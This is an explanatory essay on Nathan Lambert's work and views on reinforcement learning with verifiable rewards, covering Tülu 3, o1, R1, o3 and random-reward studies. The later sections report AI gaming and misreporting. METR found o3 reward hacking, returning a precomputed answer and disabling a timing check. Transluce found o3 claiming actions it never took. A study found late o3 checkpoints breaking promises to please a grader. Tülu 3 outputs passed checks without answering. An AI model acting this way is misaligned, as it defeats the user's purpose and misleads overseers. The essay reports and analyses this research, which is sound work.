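# Nathan Lambert on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and its limits

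## What verifiable rewards are and how Tülu 3 used them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training raises the probability of the text that led to right answers. A team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, named the method in November 2024, when it released a family of open models called Tülu 3. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, and DeepSeek's R1, released two months later, made this kind of training a priority across the industry.

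Nathan Lambert led the Tülu 3 project as a post-training lead at Ai2, and he writes Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research and open models. His earlier field was robotics and reinforcement learning, which he studied for a doctorate at Berkeley, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Nathan Lambert*. He now heads Trillium Labs, which Lambert (2026) calls his "new post-training non-profit" in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*.

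### From human preferences to a checking program

A language model starts as a base model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Post-training is everything developers do afterward to make the model useful. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell, Lambert (2026) divides it into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

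Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference training. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method in March 2022. Its developers first fine-tuned a language model on answers that people had written. They then asked people to compare answers and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

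The reward model only approximates what people like. A language model trained against it for long enough can produce text that scores well but that nobody wants, a failure known as over-optimization.

RLVR keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a function that decides whether the answer is correct. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert compares two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. Many answers would be acceptable, and scoring them requires judging clarity and helpfulness. The other asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program can extract the final number from the response and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. Usually the function must pass all the tests, though some developers give partial credit.

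The verifier in the arithmetic example checks only the final number, so a response that reaches 77 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

The team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits arithmetic, where a problem has one right answer, but it fits programming badly because many different functions can pass the same tests. The results of both kinds of task can be checked, even when nobody has written a solution in advance.

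### The objective and the training data

RLVR was the last stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. The team took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, fine-tuned them on example answers, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The preference-tuned model that came out of this was the starting point for reinforcement learning, with the objective

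$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer. The policy π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The verifier's reward *v* is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and β sets its weight.

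*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek about training a mathematics model, gives the usual form of the penalty. For each token, it is β times the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. If those logarithms add up to 50 over a whole answer, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 5 points, half of the 10 that a correct answer earns in Tülu 3. With a β of 0.01, the penalty is only half a point, so the policy can drift a long way from the starting model to earn those 10 points.

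The training set held about 30,000 prompts of three kinds:

- **Grade-school word problems from GSM8K.** The verifier takes the last number in the response and compares it with the known answer.
- **Competition problems from MATH.** The principle is the same, but the extraction is more forgiving, because answers can be fractions or expressions and the model can present them in several formats.
- **Writing instructions with checkable constraints.** The team combined ordinary prompts with constraints of the type found in the benchmark IFEval, such as using certain keywords or writing a set number of paragraphs. Each type of constraint has its own checking function.

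All three have a matching benchmark in the team's evaluation suite. The training problems were different from the test problems but closely resembled them, so over-fitting was a real possibility. The team checked for this by scoring intermediate versions of the model on the target benchmarks, and found that the training generalized to them.

### How the reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning algorithms use the advantage, which is how much better or worse an attempt scored than expected, to set how much the model changes. The reward of 10 or 0 is not enough by itself, because a correct answer carries much more information on a problem the model nearly always fails than on one it always solves.

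Tülu 3 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the same algorithm as InstructGPT. PPO uses an additional network, called a value model, to predict at each token the reward the attempt will eventually earn. If the prediction is 4 and the answer turns out to be correct, the reward is higher than predicted, so PPO shifts the policy's probabilities toward that answer.

This network is a burden to train because, as DeepSeek's researchers pointed out, it is typically about as large as the policy and has to learn a prediction for every token, even though only the last token gets a score.

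The Tülu 3 team found that the value model worked best when it started from a general reward model trained on preferences. The recipe therefore still included a learned reward model, but no longer used it to score answers. Adding that model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier. In another experiment, the team skipped preference training and began reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned only on example answers. This model reached a similar level of verifiable reward but had to move further from its starting point to do so.

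Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, removes the value model. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for a verifier that returns 1 or 0:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

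Take eight answers to one problem, two of them right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other counts give other values:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
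| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a lone correct answer among wrong ones and strongly discourages a lone wrong answer among correct ones. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt and only the KL penalty still acts on it. Problems far above or below the model's level therefore use computing time without teaching it anything. Lambert's chapter lists filtering by difficulty among the techniques that developers later adopted.

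GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It does not identify which line of a derivation was good, and relies on many samples to average out the error. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says GRPO saves memory because it needs only the policy and the reference model, while PPO also needs a value model.

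GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate ideas, although people often mention them together. Tülu 3 combined a verifier with PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a reward model trained on labels of whether answers were correct. DeepSeek R1 later combined GRPO with rule-based checking.

### What the training gained

The fair comparison for RLVR is with the preference-tuned model that it started from. For the model with 8 billion parameters (8B), the scores were:

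| Evaluation | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of the whole suite | 64.4 | 64.8 |

The three skills with a verifier improved, most clearly on the grade-school problems. Safety got worse, and nothing in the reward would have prevented that. The four changes in the table add up to 4.6 points. Averaged over the suite's twelve scores, that accounts for nearly all of the 0.4-point rise in the average, so the other changes roughly cancelled out. At 70B, the average rose from 75.9 to 76.0.

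The final stage added at most a few tenths of a point to the average score, a small gain for a method that later became so important. Lambert's launch post, *Tülu 3*, announced that the models had surpassed Meta's own instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, but that result came from the complete recipe. The final stage did show that a simple correctness signal could improve chosen skills in an already well-trained general model without lowering the average.

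The 8B run took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, or 520 GPU-hours, which is within reach of many university groups. The 405B run took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, more than twenty times as many GPU-hours. According to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), 16 of those GPUs generated answers and the other 240 did the training. Each round took about 550 seconds for generation, 1,500 seconds for training, and 25 seconds to copy the new weights to the GPUs generating answers. To save computation, the team paired the 405B policy with an 8B value model, and they suggested trying GRPO next.

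RLVR improved the MATH score more for the 405B model than for the 70B or 8B models, and Ai2 noted a similar pattern in DeepSeek's report on R1. Ai2 stopped training the 405B model because it ran out of computing time, before the MATH score had leveled off.

It is hard to say how much of the difference came from size, since the training data also differed. The 405B model trained only on MATH problems because that had worked better than a combination of GSM8K and instruction-following data, while the smaller models had done better with more varied data. Ai2 guessed that larger models benefit more from specialized data on difficult tasks, but it could not confirm this with one run at that scale and little room to tune the settings.

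### Where the gains stopped

The Tülu 3 team acknowledged two limits. First, a gain in the trained domain did not guarantee a better average score. The reward and the matching benchmark score could rise during a run while other abilities got worse, so the team had to choose among saved versions of the model based on the whole benchmark suite.

The other limit was that average scores usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, allowed more of this movement and usually brought higher verifiable rewards. The KL penalty therefore did much to keep the model generally useful, which the verifier could not do because it scored only whether an answer passed its check.

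Appendix B.4 of the Tülu 3 paper gives examples of what can go wrong, taken from instruction-following runs. One prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimeters and required the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly". With β at 0.01, the model answered with only those two words. When told to make the letter *e* appear 14 times, it wrote fourteen *e*'s separated by commas. When asked to use "craspedodromous" 25 times, it wrote only that word, 25 times. The checking function tested only the constraint, so all of these answers passed even though none said anything about the length of a pen.

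With β at 0.1, the penalty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The answers were mostly sensible. One gave the length of a pen as around 15 to 20 centimeters and included the required words, a little awkwardly. But the model also declined to write "craspedodromous" 25 times, "for brevity", so some of the improvement came from not following the instruction. At both settings, a request for five paragraphs produced five empty placeholders, "Paragraph 1" and so on.

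In his textbook chapter, Lambert writes that most developers use no reward model for mathematics and code because models are robust to over-optimization in these domains. That seems right for a problem with one numerical answer, which is hard to get without solving the problem. For code, robustness depends on the tests. *The RLVR Revolution*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Lambert, covers models that passed unit tests without writing the correct logic.

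### What was new

Ai2 called RLVR "a novel method" in its announcement of the 405B model, but the Tülu 3 paper presented it as a simplified form of existing approaches. Lambert has since played down its novelty further, saying that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning".

Earlier work supports his claim. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of 2022, had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle. Quiet-STaR had the model generate reasoning tokens before it attempted an answer, and rewarded reasoning that made the correct text more probable. TRICE, from 2023, also used known answers to improve a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer, but with a statistical sampling method instead of standard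 reinforcement learning. Other groups had used the results of running code, or checks by a theorem prover, as the training signal.

VinePPO comes closest to Tülu 3's method. It used an algorithm based on PPO, gave a binary reward for correct answers, and trained on GSM8K and MATH. Apart from the instruction-following prompts, the Tülu 3 reward had little that VinePPO lacked. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a similar method, in which a model was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own latest correct answers. This clearly beat the version that drew all its answers from the original model, which suggests that researchers already knew nine months before Tülu 3 that sampling answers from the current policy mattered.

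Tülu 3's claim to novelty therefore rests on the setting in which it used verifiable rewards. Much of the earlier work produced a specialist model or accepted losses in other abilities to improve mathematics or code. The Tülu 3 team applied one simple method to several skills at once, at the end of a general training recipe, and evaluated the result on safety, knowledge and conversation as well as the skills it trained. Lambert likewise describes the innovation as preserving a model's general abilities during such training.

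The team also coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which others adopted, and released the data, code, evaluation suite and model weights. Anyone with eight suitable GPUs could repeat the 8B run in about three days and check the 3.3-point gain on GSM8K.

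## How Lambert explained o1, R1 and o3

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it published the model's scores but kept most of the method private. It wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought well. It also published a few sample reasoning traces and two plots, which showed accuracy rising with more training and with more computation per question.

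### September 2024: o1 as a search

In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Lambert first explained o1 as "doing an online search for the user". He guessed that the model wrote several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them before continuing. In training, a process reward model would have located errors in o1's reasoning by scoring every step instead of only the final answer. He thought a single network might both write and rate the candidates.

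Lambert based part of his case on o1's price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens, as much as Anthropic had charged for its large model Claude 3 Opus, and $60 per million output tokens. Lambert believed o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o, so he looked for hidden work that would explain the price, such as generating candidates that were then discarded. The plot of accuracy against computation per question also suggested that OpenAI could adjust how much computation o1 used, for example by changing the number of candidates.

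The sample traces also suggested this. o1 wrote things like "Wait, is that right" and then changed direction, whereas earlier language models usually stuck with their mistakes. Lambert reasoned that a model would struggle to correct itself without something grading its steps.

He already knew of one piece of evidence against this, since an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert thought this description might be incomplete, though he admitted that parts of his own account were uncertain.

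### December 2024: one long chain of thought

Early in December, Lambert argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), after a lecture by Sasha Rush prompted him to reconsider. Rush listed four possible ingredients of o1: guessing and checking, process rewards, search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert concluded that OpenAI could have built o1 without process rewards or search.

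Lambert now had another explanation for the plot of o1's accuracy against computation. OpenAI could have asked o1 each test question many times without controlling the length of its answers, then sorted the answers by length and scored each group. Lambert added that every question needs enough attempts. Otherwise the long answers would come mostly from hard questions, and the curve would compare different problems.

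Lambert had evidence for the self-correction from his own laboratory. The Tülu 3 team had left some RLVR runs going well past the point where they were useful, and the model began writing "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. The verifier in those runs scored only the final result. This is his best reason because it means self-correction can be explained without a step-by-step grader, although he gave no figures for how often the behavior appeared.

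He also doubted that AlphaZero's method would transfer to language. Board games have distinct moves, but a language model would have to produce one reliable reasoning step at a time, branch from it and have each branch checked. A simpler design also fit the "Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the researcher Rich Sutton argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

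Lambert pointed out that reinforcement learning is a kind of search, since training tries many behaviors and reinforces those that earn reward. But he now denied that o1 searched through a tree of reasoning steps, either in training or while answering a user.

His account of the training changed less. He still supposed that OpenAI used other language models to find where a failed chain of thought went wrong and write a better next step. He conceded that this was similar to process rewards, except that the checking could wait until the model had reached a wrong answer. He also thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create its early training examples.

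### The cost of o3

OpenAI previewed o3 on December 20, 2024. Its highest score on ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles, was 87%, while GPT-4o had scored 5%. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, speculated that o3 searched over possible chains of thought, guided by some kind of evaluator model. Lambert disagreed the same day in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He thought the simplest explanation was that o3 used the same method as o1 at a larger scale, and he admitted that he had made the same mistake as Chollet back in September.

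He based his argument on the cost, which he read from a chart as about $5,000 per puzzle. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, that would buy roughly 80 million tokens, far too many for one answer. But the organizers had reported 1,024 samples per puzzle in the most expensive setting, which works out to about 78,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for one chain of thought. The organizers' count of 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles gives about 55,000 per sample.

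This arithmetic shows that o3 could have reached its score without tree search, but it does not rule tree search out. A statement by OpenAI's Nat McAleese, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my*, is better evidence. McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from scaling up that training.

### What DeepSeek R1 added

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a description of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experimental model called R1-Zero, which is close to a direct test of Lambert's December argument.

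To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format, and nothing scored the steps in between. Each update used 32 questions, so the full run of 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers. By comparison, Lambert wrote that Tülu 3 models normally trained for hundreds of updates, and the largest for about 50.

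R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer throughout, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. One intermediate version interrupted a derivation with "Wait, wait", much like the o1 traces that had first made Lambert think of search.

The base model might have picked up some of this behavior from its training data, which included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek had also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a smaller model that came out before o1. It then scored 22.3% on the same competition, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The method therefore worked without examples from o1, though this model scored far lower than R1-Zero.

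R1-Zero was awkward to use because its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek used a longer recipe for R1 itself, which Lambert divided into four stages in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). DeepSeek's scores after each stage show the effect of the added training. IFEval measures instruction-following, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

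| Model or stage | Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Stage 1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Stage 2 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected answers, a quarter of them general | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
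| Stage 4 (R1) | Reinforcement learning with both verifiers and preference models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics, but it was much better at following instructions and giving answers people would like. The first stage of training lowered performance in mathematics, and the second recovered most of the loss. In the last stage, DeepSeek used the preference models for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training against them could lead the policy to exploit their flaws.

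DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and tree search, the two ingredients that Lambert dropped in December. With process rewards, the researchers found it hard to define a single step of reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. The policy could also exploit a learned step-scorer. Tree search was difficult because there is an enormous number of ways to continue a text. Limiting the branches could leave the model stuck on poor solutions, and the value model meant to guide the search was hard to train.

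The researchers warned that their failures did not prove either approach unworkable. Later that year, *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into RLVR training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, so Lambert's simple method was enough to match o1 on that test. This does not show that OpenAI used the method, since different methods can produce similar scores. Lambert called R1 "surely not the only way to train these models".

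Evidence about OpenAI's training methods has to come from OpenAI. McAleese's remark supports Lambert's claim that o1 is a single model. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", which is compatible with rewards for final answers, individual steps, or both. Lambert's inference that OpenAI relied on rewards for final answers is reasonable, but neither statement confirms it.

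### Parallel sampling and the "pro" modes

A model can write several complete answers independently, and the system can then pick the most common one. This parallel sampling needs no tree of partial answers, so it is consistent with Lambert's December view. He cited a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro, the more expensive version of o1, worked this way. OpenAI's original o1 charts also included scores from a majority vote over 64 answers.

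Sampling several answers in parallel and voting on them makes a capable model more reliable. Voting raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. But a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so parallel sampling alone cannot turn an ordinary model into something like o1.

OpenAI disclosed less about o3-pro, which it called a "version of o3 with more compute for better responses" when it released the model in June 2025 (Willison, 2025). Two months earlier, Lambert had expected o3-pro to use "some sort of shallow search or refinement", so he still thought some products built around these models might use search.

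### April 2025: o3 and over-optimization

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 could search the web and run code. OpenAI had trained it to use these tools through reinforcement learning, and it decided for itself when to use them. Lambert reviewed it in a second Interconnects post on the model, *OpenAI's o3: Over-optimization is back and weirder than ever*.

He described three types of over-optimization, one for each era of reinforcement learning. In control tasks, the simulators were brittle. In his example, a simulated half-cheetah that was supposed to learn to run cartwheeled instead, because that maximized its forward speed. In RLHF, the reward models were poor, and a language model optimized too far against one would repeat random tokens. With RLVR, he thought, over-optimization makes models "super effective and even weirder". They complete the task but behave oddly and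 explain themselves badly.

R1-Zero's mixture of languages fits this third type. DeepSeek later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but performance slightly worse. A verifier that checks only the answer does not reward reasoning that people can follow. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to describe their reasoning faithfully.

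Score hacking fits less well. Lambert cited early findings by METR, which tests how well AI models work on their own. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gave the details in June 2025. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, and in every run of one AI research task. METR saw similar results with the released version.

In one case, METR asked o3 to write fast GPU code. o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing check. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 in advance not to cheat made almost no difference.

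Lambert wrote that the new over-optimization "doesn't make the models worse at outcomes", only at language and explanation. This understates the harm, because a program that copies the expected answer is useless to anyone who wanted fast code. His own team had also seen RLVR produce useless answers, when Tülu 3 models wrote only the required words without answering the question.

The research group Transluce had also found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it never took. Lambert guessed that OpenAI had rewarded successful tool calls and that the checking system had sometimes counted a fake call as real. After a few such rewards, the model would keep faking calls. He also speculated that OpenAI had used language models as judges, which are easier to fool than a test of code or mathematics. He had no access to the training data and could not check either idea.

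Some of these inventions have a rival explanation. o3 sometimes told users that it had spent a weekend reading a document it had processed in seconds. Nobody would believe this, and it doesn't help the user. But people often say such things truthfully, and a base model learns from what people write. On this reading, o3 was playing the role of a human expert, a habit from pretraining that later training had failed to remove.

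This explains the lost weekend better than Lambert's guess does, because no tool call is involved. It is less convincing where a false claim makes the work look more thorough. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Mowshowitz quotes a user who wanted oatmeal and whom o3 told that it had made several phone calls in eight seconds to confirm details about a café. A language model grading that answer might well have rewarded it. It might even have rewarded the claim about the weekend, so it is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to tell the two explanations apart, and both may be partly right.

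Lambert still called o3 "extremely bullish for the future of RL". He thought only reinforcement learning could sensibly teach a model a whole series of actions toward a complex goal, and that o3 showed this starting to work on everyday requests. When he asked it for an old animation of a boat-racing game, a classic example of over-optimization, it returned the exact file, which had taken him at least 15 minutes to find by hand a few weeks earlier. He expected more complex training to fix the oddities, and thought software could check whether a claimed action had happened. The harm so far, in his view, was "just inefficiencies and confusion".

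### Evidence from inside o3's training

More than a year later, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how o3's behavior had changed during reinforcement learning (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They used versions of the model saved at different points in one run, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether a model was doing what its developers wanted or what it believed its grader would reward. These usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers had to make them conflict.

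They made two copies of each saved version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
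|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. On average across 14 other coding evaluations, its preference for the grader's favored programming style over that of users or developers also tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend varied. The results changed comparatively little when the documents pitted two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than just easier to influence.

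This supports Lambert's view that o3's bad behavior was linked to how OpenAI trained it, with a controlled comparison instead of anecdotes. It does not test his guess about fake tool calls, and improvisation could still have caused other inventions. "Inefficiencies and confusion" also seems too mild a description, since Højmark and colleagues found that the late version broke promises even when it acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning. The released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked, so the percentages do not apply to it directly.

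## Whether the training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A gain as large as R1-Zero's on the AIME may come from the model learning to solve problems that were beyond it before, or from training that makes it solve more often the problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Lambert calls the second view the elicitation theory of post-training, in which developers extract useful behavior that the base model already has. Two studies in the spring of 2025, one of which he co-wrote, strongly supported this theory.

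### What a model can do in many attempts

An ordinary benchmark score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The pass@k test gives the model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.98¹²⁸).

Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

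$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models before and after RLVR, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually scored higher. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9% higher than its trained version at k = 128.

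In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
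| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, the model's accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 5 percentage points. Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps. Most of the loss came later, when the model was still improving quickly on its training problems but hardly at all on new ones.

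Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. It makes approaches that earned a reward more likely and other approaches less likely, and those may include one that a different problem needs. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 80% of the time and the other never. Its score at one attempt rises from 2% to 40%, but its score at 128 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

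The lists of solved problems fit this account. On the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 questions. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 questions and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but programming results showed the same pattern, and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

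Another objection is that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so success at a large enough k proves nothing. The researchers reply that they used at most 1,024 attempts, which a laboratory can run. That is a fair reply, but it makes "what the model can do" depend on the number of attempts allowed. Most users also have no answer key. If 1 of 256 answers is right and nobody can tell which, the ability is of little use to them, and a model that is right 28% of the time instead of 10% is a real improvement.

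The researchers also tested a model that had learned from R1's written reasoning instead of from its own attempts, and it beat its base model at every k. Post-training can therefore add abilities when a stronger teacher supplies them. This means the elicitation theory does not hold for all post-training, though the evidence supports it for reinforcement learning at the scale of these experiments. The run in the table had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and the researchers left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model.

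### Training on random rewards

Lambert described the other study in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* in May 2025. Graduate students at the University of Washington led the work, and he mostly helped explain the result. The students trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with extra mathematical training, and replaced the verifier with worse and worse substitutes, including one that rewarded only wrong answers and another that gave rewards at random.

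Some figures changed between Lambert's post and the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. These are the gains on the benchmark MATH-500, in percentage points:

| What earned the reward | Lambert's post | The paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| Only wrong answers | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Any answer in the required format | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 | 21.4 |

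In both versions, random rewards produced well over half of the gain from true rewards. Llama and OLMo models did not benefit in this way. Correct labels worked better for them than the substitutes, according to the team's slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025).

The researchers traced much of the difference to a behavior they called code reasoning, in which Qwen2.5-Math writes a short Python program in its answer and predicts the output without running it. It did this in about 65% of answers before training and more than 90% after training on spurious rewards, and its accuracy rose as code reasoning became more frequent. Rewarding wrong answers could work for a similar reason, since the slides suggest that many of them still follow the format, contain mostly reasonable steps, or differ only slightly from the right answer.

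The model's starting score was also misleadingly low. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team put meaningless placeholder text in the prompt and saw a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt, without any training.

### How a random reward can change a model

Random rewards don't favor code on average, even though most of Qwen's answers contain it. GRPO gives unrewarded answers a negative advantage, and code answers go unrewarded at the same rate as any others. Averaged over many random rewards, the advantage of every kind of answer is zero, so the frequency of code in Qwen's answers doesn't explain the effect.

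Shao and colleagues looked instead at a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of answers, and the limit keeps the policy from moving too far on the basis of that batch. For each token, the algorithm maximizes

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),\qquad r=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here r is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and Â is the advantage. With ε at 0.2, the update stops raising the probability of a token in a rewarded answer once that probability has grown by 20%. A token that started at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one that started at 0.5 can rise to 0.6.

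Clipping limits how far a very likely token's probability can fall, but not how far it can rise. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping stopped its rise, which is impossible, but when its answer goes unrewarded, clipping stops its fall at 0.68. Increases always count in full and some decreases do not, so they no longer cancel out, and the token tends to become even more likely. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already does most. In Qwen2.5-Math that was code reasoning, which happened to help.

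To test this, the team removed clipping. Lambert reported that the results were exactly what they had hoped for. The slides use more cautious wording, describing performance without clipping as more erratic, with "little or no improvement observed on average".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got a different result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less than the ordinary updates. A Llama model already trained on R1's reasoning also improved under random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before the unclipped training became unstable and the model's accuracy collapsed.

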